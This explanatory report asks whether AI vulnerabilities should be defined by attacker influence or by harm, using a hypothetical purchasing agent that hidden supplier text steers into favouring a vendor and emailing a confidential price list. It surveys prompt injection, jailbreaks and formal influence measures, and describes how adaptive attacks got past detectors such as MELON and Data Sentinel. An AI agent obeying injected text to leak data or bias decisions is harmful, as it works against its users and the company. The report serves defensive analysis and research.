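# Should AI vulnerabilities be defined by attacker influence or by harm?

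## How attackers steer AI systems, and what it means to fix a flaw

An AI vulnerability is a flaw in an AI system that an attacker can exploit. In many cases, the system reads text that an outsider wrote, such as a web page or an email, and the text changes what the system does. Developers can try to stop the text from steering the system, or they can let it steer the system but make sure that this cannot lead to damage. The people who report, repair and catalogue these flaws disagree about whether the second response removes the vulnerability.

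### Models, prompts and agents

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text. It does this one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, by predicting which token is likely to come next. In a commercial product, the prompt usually comes from several sources. The developer writes standing instructions, called the system prompt. The user adds a request, and the software around the model adds whatever material the request calls for, such as a document to summarise.

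A model by itself only produces text. To let it act, developers connect it to tools, which are functions, such as searching the web or sending email, that the surrounding software can run. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, often over many steps. At each step, the model's output names a tool and supplies its inputs, and the software runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt for the next step. If the tool fetches a web page, the page's text is then in the same prompt as the developer's instructions.

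Security engineers sort these inputs by who could have written them. They normally trust the system prompt and the user's request, but not web pages, incoming email or product reviews, which anyone might have written and which an agent often needs to do its work. A model has no built-in way to keep trusted and untrusted text apart, because every token in the prompt feeds the same prediction, whoever wrote it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so programmers can write queries in a form that guarantees the engine will never run the data as a command.

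### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the system, and indirect when the text arrives in a web page, email or file that the model reads. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out that a third party mounts the indirect attack, often harming the system's own user. The attacker needs no account or access to the system, only control over something it will read.

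A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to break its developer's rules, for instance by producing material it was trained to refuse. Definitions vary. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a software security non-profit's list of risks, classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, while Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak as an attack by the system's primary user. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but is usually the target when a system reads a poisoned web page.

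Attackers often aim to exfiltrate private data, meaning to send it to someone who should not have it. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the attacks the company sees most often against ChatGPT try to send secret information from a conversation to a third party. Outside researchers reported one such attack in 2025, an email that looked like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring. In testing, it worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails.

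Text that website owners plant for any agent that visits succeeds much less often. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses that found about 15,300 confirmed injections, most of them invisible to human visitors. They took effect at most 8% of the time when models received the page as plain text, and between 0.2% and 1.1% of the time when the input kept the page's structural cues. OpenAI's 50% is probably higher because more effort went into that attack. Somebody wrote the restructuring email with one kind of request in mind. Some text on the open web does seek money, though. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

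### A purchasing assistant and two suppliers

Suppose a company buys parts through an AI agent, a purchasing assistant that can also send email and make payments. An employee asks it to choose between two suppliers, A and B. The assistant reads both suppliers' web pages and compares their offers with a confidential list of what the company pays for each part before choosing.

Someone has put text on B's page that human visitors cannot see. The text is meant to make the assistant favour B and email the price list to an outsider. Before any repair, the assistant does both, picking B where it would otherwise have picked A.

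Both halves of the example are plausible. David C describes a candidate who hides text in a CV so that a recruiter's scoring system will approve them for an interview. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives a closer case, a program that summarises product reviews for shoppers. The program has no tools and cannot buy anything, but the paper still counts it as a threat that a planted review could promote one product or discredit its rivals. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) summarises earlier research that found the same effect in commercial search assistants, and also found that recommendation rates fall for all products as more sellers use the technique. As for the stolen price list, Vassilev and colleagues describe injected text that makes a model inside an email program forward messages to an attacker's inbox. OpenAI lists forwarding a sensitive email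 and sending money among the possible results of a successful attack on the agent in its Atlas browser.

### The words for flaws and repairs

Software security has established terms for what went wrong in the purchasing assistant. A weakness is a type of design or coding error that can lead to vulnerabilities. Here, it is putting untrusted text and instructions into one prompt and relying on the model to tell them apart. A vulnerability is the resulting flaw in a particular product. In this case, text on a supplier's page can steer this assistant and its use of the tools it has. An exploit is the input or procedure that takes advantage of the vulnerability, in this case the hidden text.

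Attackers can exploit one vulnerability in many ways. CERT/CC's *Analysis and Remediation*, guidance from a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, warns developers that a report often describes only one path to a flaw when others exist. If the company only blocked the exact text on B's page, the attacker could reword it.

CERT/CC also separates two kinds of repair, using definitions from the US Department of Defense. Remediation, or a fix, eliminates the vulnerability, while mitigation reduces its impact without removing it. According to the guidance, a full fix is nearly always preferable, and developers should treat mitigation as temporary at best.

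Applying that distinction requires knowing what the vulnerability is, and the standard definitions differ. MITRE's *CWE Glossary*, which accompanies a public catalogue of weakness types, limits the term to flaws whose exploitation damages confidentiality, integrity or availability, that is, the secrecy of data, its correctness, or people's ability to use the system. OWASP's definition of prompt injection is broader. It counts a vulnerability whenever prompts alter the model's behaviour or output "in unintended ways", and treats any resulting damage separately, since that varies with the application. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability* defines the term as whatever allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. This clearly covers the emailed price list, since any company has a rule against that. The tilted choice is harder to classify, because few companies have written down that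 a supplier's page may influence a purchase only through its prices and delivery times, even if most would agree to the rule when asked.

### Two repairs, two criteria

The developer of the purchasing assistant could try two repairs. The first is to change the model so that it ignores the hidden text, however the attacker words it. The assistant then compares the suppliers on their offers, picks A, and sends no email to the outsider. The second is to leave the model alone and change the email tool so that it delivers only to addresses inside the company. The hidden text still influences the model, so the assistant picks B and may try to send the price list, but the tool blocks the message. This example assumes that the list can't leave the company any other way.

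Whether each repair fixes the flaw depends on which of two criteria one holds.

Under the influence criterion, a flaw exists as long as the attacker can steer the system, and it is fixed when the attacker no longer can.

Under the harm criterion, a flaw exists only if steering the AI system leads to a harmful consequence, and the flaw is fixed once the developer has blocked that consequence.

Attacker influence here means that input controlled by an attacker changes what the system says or does. Harm means a consequence that someone is entitled to be protected from, such as leaked data or an unauthorised payment.

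| | Model ignores the hidden text | Assistant cannot email outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text tilt the choice towards B? | No | Yes |
| Does the price list reach the outsider? | No | No |
| Verdict on the influence criterion | Fixed | Not fixed |
| Verdict on the harm criterion | Fixed | Fixed |

The criteria agree about the first repair because stopping the steering also stops the leak. They disagree about the second because blocking the email stops the leak but not the steering. The steering that remains is residual influence, meaning attacker influence left over after a fix has blocked the known harm. In CERT/CC's terms, the change to the email tool is a mitigation under the influence criterion and a remediation under the harm criterion.

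Engineers at OpenAI say an attacker needs both a "source", a way to influence the system, and a "sink", a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The change to the model closes the source, while the change to the email tool closes a sink but leaves the source open.

In the table, the second repair passes the harm criterion only on the assumption that the leak counts as a harm and the tilted choice does not. The company might well object that it is entitled to a fair comparison, especially if the assistant goes on to pay B. Vassilev and colleagues give this objection some support, since they count an attack as an integrity violation when it makes a system work against its intended objectives and produce output that serves the attacker's. If the tilted choice is also a harm, the flaw is still open under both criteria, so part of the disagreement over the second repair is about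 which outcomes count as harms.

### What depends on the choice

The definition most immediately affects whether the people who find these flaws get paid. Many companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. GitHub does not reward reports showing only that untrusted content can influence or redirect the output of its coding assistant, Copilot. A prompt injection report may qualify if it demonstrates a concrete security impact, such as exposing data from another customer's repository or taking an action without the required confirmation. Microsoft pays between $100 and $30,000 for flaws in its Copilot products and also requires a demonstrated security impact. Under rules like GitHub's, a researcher who showed only the purchasing assistant's tilt towards B would earn nothing, but one who showed the price list reaching an outsider's inbox might qualify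 for a reward.

The choice of criterion also affects what engineers work on. A team that uses the influence criterion will work on the model and its inputs, for example by training the model to disregard instructions in web pages or by marking untrusted text as such. A team that uses the harm criterion will work on tools and permissions instead. Many developers do some of both. OpenAI reports that its safety training makes its agent refuse most of the data exfiltration attempts the company knows of. For the rest, it has built a check called Safe Url, which is designed to detect when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party and then either ask the user to confirm or block the transmission. If Safe Url worked perfectly, a team using the harm criterion could close a report about leaked conversations, while a team using the influence criterion would keep it open for as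 long as attackers could still get the agent to attempt a leak.

Finally, customers are told that a flaw is "fixed" but not which criterion was used. Microsoft's *AI Application Security Series 1*, a guide for organisations that adopt AI tools, describes EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw through which a crafted email could make Copilot leak limited internal data without the victim's knowledge. The guide calls EchoLeak "now fixed", then warns that hidden prompts can subtly influence Copilot's summaries. Both statements can be true, because the first is about a particular leak and the second is about influence in general. But a reader could easily take the first to mean that a stranger's email no longer affects what Copilot writes, which Microsoft does not claim. The purchasing company would face the same ambiguity after the change to its email tool. A notice that the flaw was fixed would be accurate about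 the price list, but a manager who relied on it when approving the order from B would be trusting a comparison that the attacker had already skewed.

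## Defining a vulnerability by attacker influence

Applying the influence criterion requires a measure of how much an outsider's text changes what a system does. It also requires a rule for which changes count, because suppliers' pages are supposed to affect the purchasing assistant's choice.

### Measuring influence

Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, so the purchasing assistant might choose supplier A on one run and supplier B on the next, even if nothing on the suppliers' pages has changed. What an attacker changes is the probability of each outcome. To measure that change, hold the trusted input fixed (the developer's instructions and the employee's request) and vary the untrusted input (here, B's page). Each version of the page gives a probability distribution over the assistant's outputs. Influence is the largest distance between any two of these distributions:

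influence = max over *u*, *u*′ of TV( P(· | *t*, *u*), P(· | *t*, *u*′) )

Here *t* is the trusted input, *u* and *u*′ are two versions of the untrusted input, and P(· | *t*, *u*) is the distribution of outputs when the system receives *t* and *u*. TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum, over all outputs, of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities.

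Suppose the assistant picks A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time when B's page is neutral. With the attacker's page, it picks A 45% of the time and B 55%. The distance is half of (|0.60 − 0.45| + |0.40 − 0.55|), or 0.15. Over 100 purchases, the attacker's page would move about 15 orders from A to B.

Total variation distance ranges from 0, when swapping the pages makes no difference, to 1, when the two pages never lead to the same output. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) notes that a bound on this distance between two language models also limits how far any test result can differ between them. The same holds for two pages. If influence over everything the assistant does is at most 0.15, switching pages can't raise the probability of any event, such as emailing the price list to an outsider, by more than 15 percentage points. If influence is zero, no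 page can cause a leak, so the system also passes the harm criterion.

The 0.15 in the example covers only the choice between A and B. If the output is the exact wording of the assistant's recommendation, even a new product name could bring the distance close to 1, because recommendations with different names never match. Anyone who reports a figure for influence therefore has to say which outputs it covers.

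A single attack also gives only a lower bound on influence. The page in the example shows that influence is at least 0.15. If a tester finds no page that works, influence could still be above zero, because a page nobody tried might work.

Alpay and Alpay (2026) give a similar definition in *AgentSecBench*. They fix the system prompt and the user's request, let an adversary choose the untrusted text, and require the probability of a forbidden event to stay within some small ε of its probability with a benign text. Their definition concerns the probability of one event chosen in advance, such as the disclosure of a secret, instead of the largest change in any output. It also lets the system depend on any content the application's policy allows it to use. In their experiments, the event was the appearance of an exact marker string in the output. Finding the marker proves a violation, but they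 acknowledge that its absence proves much less, because a paraphrased secret would escape the check.

### Noninterference, or zero influence

A system satisfies noninterference if untrusted input has no influence over it. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced this property for computers that hold secrets at several levels of clearance. According to SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, one part of a system is noninterfering with another if nothing it does can influence the outputs that the other part sees afterwards. In the original setting, users with low clearance must see the same outputs whatever users with high clearance do, which prevents secrets from leaking to them.

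The same idea can also apply to an attacker's influence on a system. *Security Properties through the Lens of Modal Logic* (2023) describes integrity as the property that no untrusted party influences trusted data, with untrusted data in the role that secrets have in confidentiality. For the purchasing assistant, noninterference would mean that it is equally likely to choose A whatever B's page contains.

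Nobody can check noninterference by looking at one run. A run is acceptable only if the system can also produce a matching run that looks the same to users with low clearance but leaves out everything the users with high clearance did. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) contrasts this with rules such as "The system may not write to the network after reading from a file", which an auditor can test on each run separately. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement like noninterference a hyperproperty, meaning a property of the whole set of a system's possible runs.

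If a log records that the assistant read B's page and ordered from B, the page may have had no influence on the order or determined it completely. Finding out requires knowing what the assistant would have done with a different page. Because the assistant is partly random, one run with each page is not enough. Telling a 60% preference for A from a 45% one takes about 170 runs with each page, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. By contrast, a log in which the price list goes to an outsider is enough to show that something went wrong. Incident records are therefore much better evidence of leaks than of influence, which usually takes an experiment to establish.

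Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, ran paired experiments on 450 tasks in which an agent picked its next action. They kept a statement's wording and position fixed and changed only the label that marked its source as trusted or untrusted. Changing the label changed the agent's action in 5.4% of cases where the statement competed with the right action, and in 1.7% where it supported the right action. The labels therefore had some effect, but a competing statement labelled untrusted still reduced the models' support for the right action about half as much as the same statement labelled trusted.

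They also describe how a correct result can hide influence. In their example, an agent has to email a contract to Alice, and its prompt contains her address from a trusted directory along with an untrusted note that names someone else. The agent uses the right address, but if the directory lookup had failed, it might have sent the contract to the person named in the note.

### Legitimate and illegitimate influence

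Now suppose B honestly cuts its price by 10% and updates its page. The assistant should become more likely to choose B, but noninterference forbids this. *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (Askarov and Myers, 2011) calls noninterference "too rigid" because many programs that people consider secure need to break it in limited ways. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) makes the same objection for AI agents, which are useful because outside content affects what they do.

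An assistant that is harder to influence can be a worse assistant. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested AI shopping agents in a mock online store, varying the prices, ratings and reviews at random. The agents mostly responded in the direction a sensible shopper would. But when one of several otherwise identical products was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to pick it about 9% of the time. If security is measured by raw influence, an assistant that overlooks a price cut looks more secure than one that notices it.

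The influence criterion is only usable, then, if it counts some influence and ignores the rest. Researchers have drawn the line in several places. Four versions of B's page, all of which make the assistant favour B, show where each line falls:

- B honestly cuts its price.
- Hidden text instructs the assistant to choose B.
- A false review praises B's parts.
- B makes no false claims but rewrites its page after testing which wording appeals to models.

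**Counting only instructions.** *On Task, Off Track* (2026) defines prompt injection as an attacker's attempt to redirect a system by writing an instruction into untrusted content. The system may use the content to inform its task, but an instruction in it can't change what the user asked for or authorise anything more. This definition covers the hidden instruction but not the price cut.

A definition that covers only instructions to the model misses false reviews. Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *ANTIDOTE*, added a sentence of generic praise to some reviews of the product that a model had ranked last. The praise contained no instructions and no facts about the product. With both models they tested, the product's average rank across 20 product categories improved steadily as they added the sentence to more of its reviews. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGEO*, list seven ways a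 seller can rewrite a page to promote a flawed product, and only one of them is an instruction to the model. The others include claiming a feature that the product lacks, leaving out a limitation that matters to the buyer, and styling the seller's own page as an independent buyer's guide. Their strongest attack raised the rate at which a flawed product reached the agent's top three by 83.2 percentage points. Some of their attacks combined instructions with other methods, so that figure doesn't measure what a seller can do without instructions.

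A definition that counts instructions also includes too many cases. Siu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* that an instruction inside a document can be legitimate, for example when it comes from the user and fits the task. They count something as an indirect prompt injection only when the agent follows an instruction from an unauthorised source and the resulting action doesn't serve the user's task. Dongol describes a calendar assistant that sends its owner's availability to anyone who requests a meeting. If an attacker's email orders it to send the calendar and it obeys, the attacker learns no more than an ordinary meeting request would have revealed.

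One option is to count only influence over which actions the agent takes. *CausalArmor* (2026) describes a defence that focuses on "privileged actions", such as running code, writing data and sending messages, and checks whether untrusted text caused them. This approach works well for the emailed price list, because the assistant would not otherwise have sent that email.

Counting only influence over the agent's actions works badly for the choice of supplier. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) distinguishes injections that change an agent's actions from those that change only the details it passes to a tool, such as a recipient or an amount. The supplier's name is one of these details, and the assistant places one order whichever page it reads. Influence over the action "place an order" is therefore zero, although influence over who receives the order is 0.15. Treating "order from A" and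 "order from B" as different actions would count the hidden instruction, but it would also count the honest price cut, because both change which supplier receives the order.

**A definition could count only influence that the user would not endorse.** In research on information flow, which tracks how data moves through programs, Askarov and Myers use "endorsement" to mean deliberately letting untrusted information affect a trusted decision. The counterpart for secrets is declassification, the deliberate release of confidential information.

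Their example is a service that must hold back new data until an embargo ends. Someone requesting the data supplies the time of the request. If the program uses the stated time without checking it, the requester can lie and get the data early. If the program first checks that the stated time is in the past, it can safely endorse the value and act on it. The requester still influences the program, but only in a way that its designer has accepted.

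This gives a narrower version of the influence measure. If *e*(*u*) is the part of the page that the user is willing to act on, such as the price and the delivery time, the narrower measure is the largest distance over pairs of pages for which *e*(*u*) = *e*(*u*′). When B cuts its price, *e*(*u*) changes and the comparison is excluded, but when B adds a hidden instruction, *e*(*u*) stays the same and the whole 0.15 counts. Alpay and Alpay's definition similarly compares only texts with the same permitted content.

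The leak of the price list needs a separate condition. Robust declassification means that an active attacker "cannot learn more by interfering" than a passive one who only observes, as *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real--Ideal Paradigm* (2026) puts it. The purchasing assistant fails this condition because a supplier who only watched would never receive the price list. For systems that endorse some inputs and release some secrets, *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) requires that two attacks which lead the system to endorse the same value also have the same effect on what it later releases. Two pages with the same price and delivery time would then have to lead to the same emails.

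The false review is harder to classify. Its influence is legitimate if the user is willing to act on any review. If the user accepts only reviews by real customers, its influence is illegitimate, but the assistant may be unable to tell real reviews from false ones. The page tuned to appeal to models raises a different problem, because its claims are all true. Allouah and colleagues gave an AI seller competitors' sales data and had it rewrite product descriptions. The product gained an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points of market share, depending on the shopping agent, and the gain was significant in a quarter of the experiments. Strictly, *e*(*u*) has not changed, so all of that gain counts as attacker influence. Yet some rewriting only makes true and relevant facts easier to find, and few buyers would object to that. Wen and colleagues compare each manipulated page with a truthful one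 that has the same format and still states the product's limitation, so they don't penalise a seller just for writing clearly.

| Reason the assistant favours B | Any influence | Only instructions | Only which actions it takes | Only influence the user would not endorse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest price cut | Counts | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
| Hidden instruction to choose B | Counts | Counts | Does not count, unless it also triggers an extra action | Counts |
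| False review | Counts | Does not count | Does not count | Counts if the user accepts only genuine reviews |
| True page tuned to appeal to models | Counts | Does not count | Does not count | Depends on whether the user accepts persuasive wording |

Endorsement gives the most sensible answers of the three, but someone has to decide what the user endorses. Dongol objects that every task needs a new policy on what an agent may release. The decision also varies within a task. Liao and colleagues judge the tool and each of its inputs separately, so a source may have authority over one but not another. For example, B's page may determine the price in the order, but not who receives the assistant's emails.

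People don't always agree on these judgments, even with written rules. Liao and colleagues gave three outside annotators a guide and asked them to label 2,400 combinations of a decision and a piece of context. The annotators agreed about 85% of the time on whether the context was an unauthorised rival to the right answer, and 67% of the time on the full set of four labels. A bug report that depended on such a judgment could easily end in a dispute between the researcher and the developer.

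### OWASP's definition

The best-known influence definition in use is OWASP's, under which a prompt injection occurs when prompts change a model's behaviour "in unintended ways". One of OWASP's examples is a job applicant's doctored résumé, much like the CV with hidden text that David C describes. It counts as a prompt injection even though no data leaves the system and no tool runs. By the same reasoning, the purchasing assistant's tilt towards B would count too.

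The definition doesn't require an attacker. In another of OWASP's examples, a company puts an instruction in a job advert to help it spot applications written by AI. An applicant who doesn't know about the instruction asks a model to improve a résumé for the job and accidentally triggers the detection. OWASP calls this unintentional injection. The influence criterion, as this report uses it, would not count this case because nobody who controlled the input was trying to attack the applicant's system, although the company clearly could have done so by the same route.

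The word "unintended" in OWASP's definition limits which influence counts, as endorsement does in the narrower measure, and both leave unclear whose view decides. A developer who builds an assistant to read reviews intends reviews to affect its choices, but the employee using it presumably doesn't intend a fake review to do so. The developer could therefore call the fake review a limitation of the product while the employee calls it a vulnerability, and both could cite OWASP's definition.

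### The precedent of adversarial examples

Image recognition researchers had already worked with an influence criterion for years. They showed that a slight change to a picture, often too small for a person to notice, could make a model mislabel it. Such pictures became known as adversarial examples. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) reviewed the work on defences and inferred a common set of rules that applied to well over fifty papers. The attacker receives a randomly drawn image, may change it by up to a fixed amount, and wins if the model gives it a wrong label, whether or not the error has any further effect. The standard score was the share of images on which the attacker won, or the share on which the attacker failed.

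A changed label was a reasonable test because the attacker could make only limited changes to the picture. If the picture still shows a cat, "cat" is still the right answer, and any other label is an error. In terms of the narrower measure, the limit is meant to keep the endorsed part of the input constant, so any influence that remains is illegitimate. An attacker who writes a supplier's page has no such limit, and the assistant's task may have no single right answer.

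Gilmer and colleagues objected that these games had little to do with security. Papers often imagined an attacker who makes tiny alterations to a stop sign so that self-driving cars crash. But such an attacker could cover the sign or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because signs blow down. They also questioned whether anyone should want a classifier that resists invisible changes but does worse on ordinary signs. They searched for a real system where attackers would need to make changes people couldn't detect, and found no compelling example.

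They mainly criticized the limit on what the attacker may do, and their own framework also counts a labelling error as a successful attack, so their argument only partly supports the harm criterion. But they also ask researchers to name a realistic attacker whose goal the error would serve, and a report that a page can shift an assistant's wording would often not meet that request.

The stop sign argument applies less well to prompt injection. Hidden text on a web page costs almost nothing to write, and the attacker may have no easier way to reach a company's price list. The search of the open web also showed that people do plant such text. A supplier who wants more orders could instead advertise or lower its prices, but both cost money.

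The image research also showed how hard it is to establish that an attacker has little influence. Each defence paper had to search for the worst possible change to an image, and stopping the search too early makes the defence look stronger than it is. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later work found to be weaker than first reported.

### The argument for removing the cause

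The main argument for the influence criterion has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If an attacker can steer a system, the attacker can steer it to many different ends.
2. Nobody can list all of those ends in advance.
3. Blocking harmful ends one by one will therefore leave some open, so the developer has to remove the cause, which is the steering itself.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) traces that steering to the mixing of trusted and untrusted text in one prompt.

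One objection to premise 1 is that steering a system to one end doesn't prove that it will go to another. The page that moves 15 orders in 100 from A to B might never get the assistant to email anyone. The premise still looks strong for hidden instructions, because the model processes an instruction to prefer B in the same way as an instruction to send the price list, and the attacker can keep rewording whichever one fails. Dongol analyses a worst-case model that may obey anything it has read, because tests against known attacks can't show that no attack succeeds. The premise is much weaker for false reviews and tuned pages, which sway the assistant between options it was already weighing. Nobody has a reason to think that generic praise for a product will make an agent send out a confidential file.

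A defender of the harm criterion can reply to premise 2 that it is enough to list the system's tools, without listing the attacker's ends. An attacker may have many goals, but an assistant that can only send email and make payments has only two ways of doing damage directly. Dongol proves a result along these lines for agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted, assuming that each injection makes a single tool call. If a monitor removes every tool that an injected instruction could call, no later than the moment the agent first reads untrusted content, and never restores them, then the injection lets the attacker learn nothing that the task itself would not have revealed. The proof doesn't require anyone to guess what the attacker wants.

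But many tasks need their tools after the untrusted text arrives. The purchasing assistant has to read the suppliers' pages before it can place an order. If it keeps the ordering tool, the attacker can still affect which supplier it names. Dongol's result doesn't apply here because it concerns leaks, not attacks that misdirect an agent without revealing anything. The attacker can also influence the assistant's written advice, which a manager may act on. OWASP's list of possible outcomes, which it describes as incomplete, includes biased output and the manipulation of critical decisions. Premise 2 is therefore strongest for systems that advise or choose, because an ordinary-looking answer from them can cause harm.

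The conclusion follows from the two premises only if developers can also remove the cause without unacceptable drawbacks. The most direct way to remove it, keeping all outside text away from the model, would leave the purchasing assistant with nothing to compare. OWASP doubts that a foolproof method of prevention exists, and several of its recommended measures, such as minimal access rights and human approval for risky actions, limit the damage rather than the attacker's influence.

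A supporter of the influence criterion can reply that only influence the user would not endorse has to be removed, so the assistant can still respond to prices. They can also reply that a flaw is still a flaw when nobody knows how to repair it. That is a correct use of the word "flaw", but it makes the criterion less useful for deciding when a repair is finished. If no defence can eliminate illegitimate influence, a report against the purchasing assistant stays open permanently, even after the developer has made sure that the price list can't leak. How often that would happen depends on how well defences work against attackers who adapt to them.

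## Can attacker influence be removed?

Developers try to reduce attacker influence by training models to ignore outsiders' instructions, screening what the models read, and redesigning agents so that outside text cannot determine their actions. Training and screening make an injection less likely to work. A redesign can prevent some injections entirely, but others may work about as well as before.

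### Training models to rank instructions by source

A developer can train a model to weigh instructions by their source, so that the developer's instructions outrank the user's and text from a web page has no authority. In adversarial training, an automated attacker writes injections, and the model learns to ignore them and carry on with the user's request. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released that September, describes such training against an attacker called GPT-Red. Google DeepMind (2025) trained its Gemini models on injections designed to extract sensitive information.

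In the purchasing assistant example, this training targets the hidden text. Even if it worked perfectly, false reviews and tuned pages would still influence the assistant, because they contain no instructions for it to ignore.

In OpenAI's own tests, resistance to indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, so the failure rate fell from about 1 in 27 to about 1 in 480. Astra also resisted 99.99% of users' direct attempts to override the developer's instructions. The training seems to do little harm to performance on normal tasks, since Google DeepMind reports no significant effect on Gemini's.

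Attackers who can keep revising their text do better. SecurityWeek, a trade news site, describes a Google DeepMind test with a program that wrote injections, tried them on the model, dropped the failures and developed the promising ones. In an email scenario, the program's success rate fell from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. Both models are now old, but the result shows that even after a real improvement, an attacker can still succeed more than half the time.

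### Screening what the model reads

A detector is a separate model, usually a small one, that classifies text as safe or as a likely injection before the main model acts on it. Developers like detectors because they can add one without changing the main model. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* lists them as one of several defenses for Gemini, along with asking the user to confirm an action. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model describes "probes" that inspect the result of each tool call and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction.

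Most detectors learn from known injections and harmless text, so they work best on injections that resemble the known ones. An attacker can instead phrase a request as routine company procedure, which looks much like the real procedures in the same inbox. A detector strict enough to catch such a request would also block a lot of harmless email, and each false alarm may stop an agent from finishing a legitimate task.

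*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) describes two detectors that look for influence instead of suspicious wording. Data Sentinel gives a model a trivial secret task along with the untrusted text. If the model fails the task, the text has presumably diverted it. MELON runs an agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the untrusted text probably caused it, since the user's request was no longer there to prompt it. MELON resembles the paired experiments that measure influence, but it varies the trusted input and holds the untrusted input fixed.

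### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, typically against a fixed set of old attacks or a generic automated attack not adapted to the defence.

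For each defence, the team picked the method it thought most likely to work and assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. Each automated method repeatedly proposed an attack, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attack. One used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model on its scores. Another had a language model suggest variations on the best attacks so far, and a third used the target model's internal calculations to find changes that would help. The team also ran an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

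| Defence against prompt injection | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses special markers to set trusted text apart | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect injections in the text | Above 90% |
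| PIGuard | Detects injections in the text | 71% |
| MELON | Compares tool calls across two runs | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the method |

The fixed attacks in a standard benchmark had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompting methods and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The automated attacks also got past Data Sentinel every time. Defences against jailbreaks did no better, and Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, failed every time.

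The attacks on the two influence tests are the most relevant to the influence criterion. MELON failed against text that steered the agent in the real run but not when the agent was only summarising. Data Sentinel failed against text that kept the assigned task in name but redefined its terms. Each test makes one comparison, so an attacker can evade it by using an influence that the comparison doesn't reveal.

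The percentages are not comparable between defences, because the team followed each original paper's test setup. Some attacks also had help that a real attacker might lack, such as the detector's confidence score after every try. The human competitors had much less information but still did better. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the humans collectively succeeded in every one. This shows that a successful attack existed for each scenario, but it is weak evidence of what a single attacker could do in an afternoon, because hundreds of people were trying and one success was enough to count a scenario as broken.

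Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as a limited layer that stops unsophisticated attacks.

### System cards from late 2026

Newer models resist known injections far better than older ones. Anthropic and OpenAI both report results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions in attacking AI agents. Gray Swan built the benchmark from about 1,800 of the competitors' attacks that had worked on several models. The attacks try to make agents steal or destroy data, compromise a system or move money.

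An attacker's estimated chance of success against Claude Fable 5.1 is 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. For Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, it is 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. OpenAI reports 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra at fifteen attempts, down from 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The best model from another developer in Anthropic's comparison, which predates Astra's release by two days, was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% with fifteen attempts. Most others were between 24% and 53%. The gap between 8.5% and 9.2% means little because the two companies used slightly different sets of attacks and possibly different safeguards. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 with the model it announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

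The benchmark's attacks are fixed, and Anthropic warns, citing Nasr and colleagues, that fixed attacks can give a false sense of security. It therefore also reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on 40 coding scenarios and that gets 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan later built a stronger version, with longer training and more varied attacks, and ran it on the same 40 scenarios.

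| Model | Attempts that succeeded, earlier Shade | Attempts that succeeded, stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes switched on | Scenarios broken at least once, stronger Shade with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
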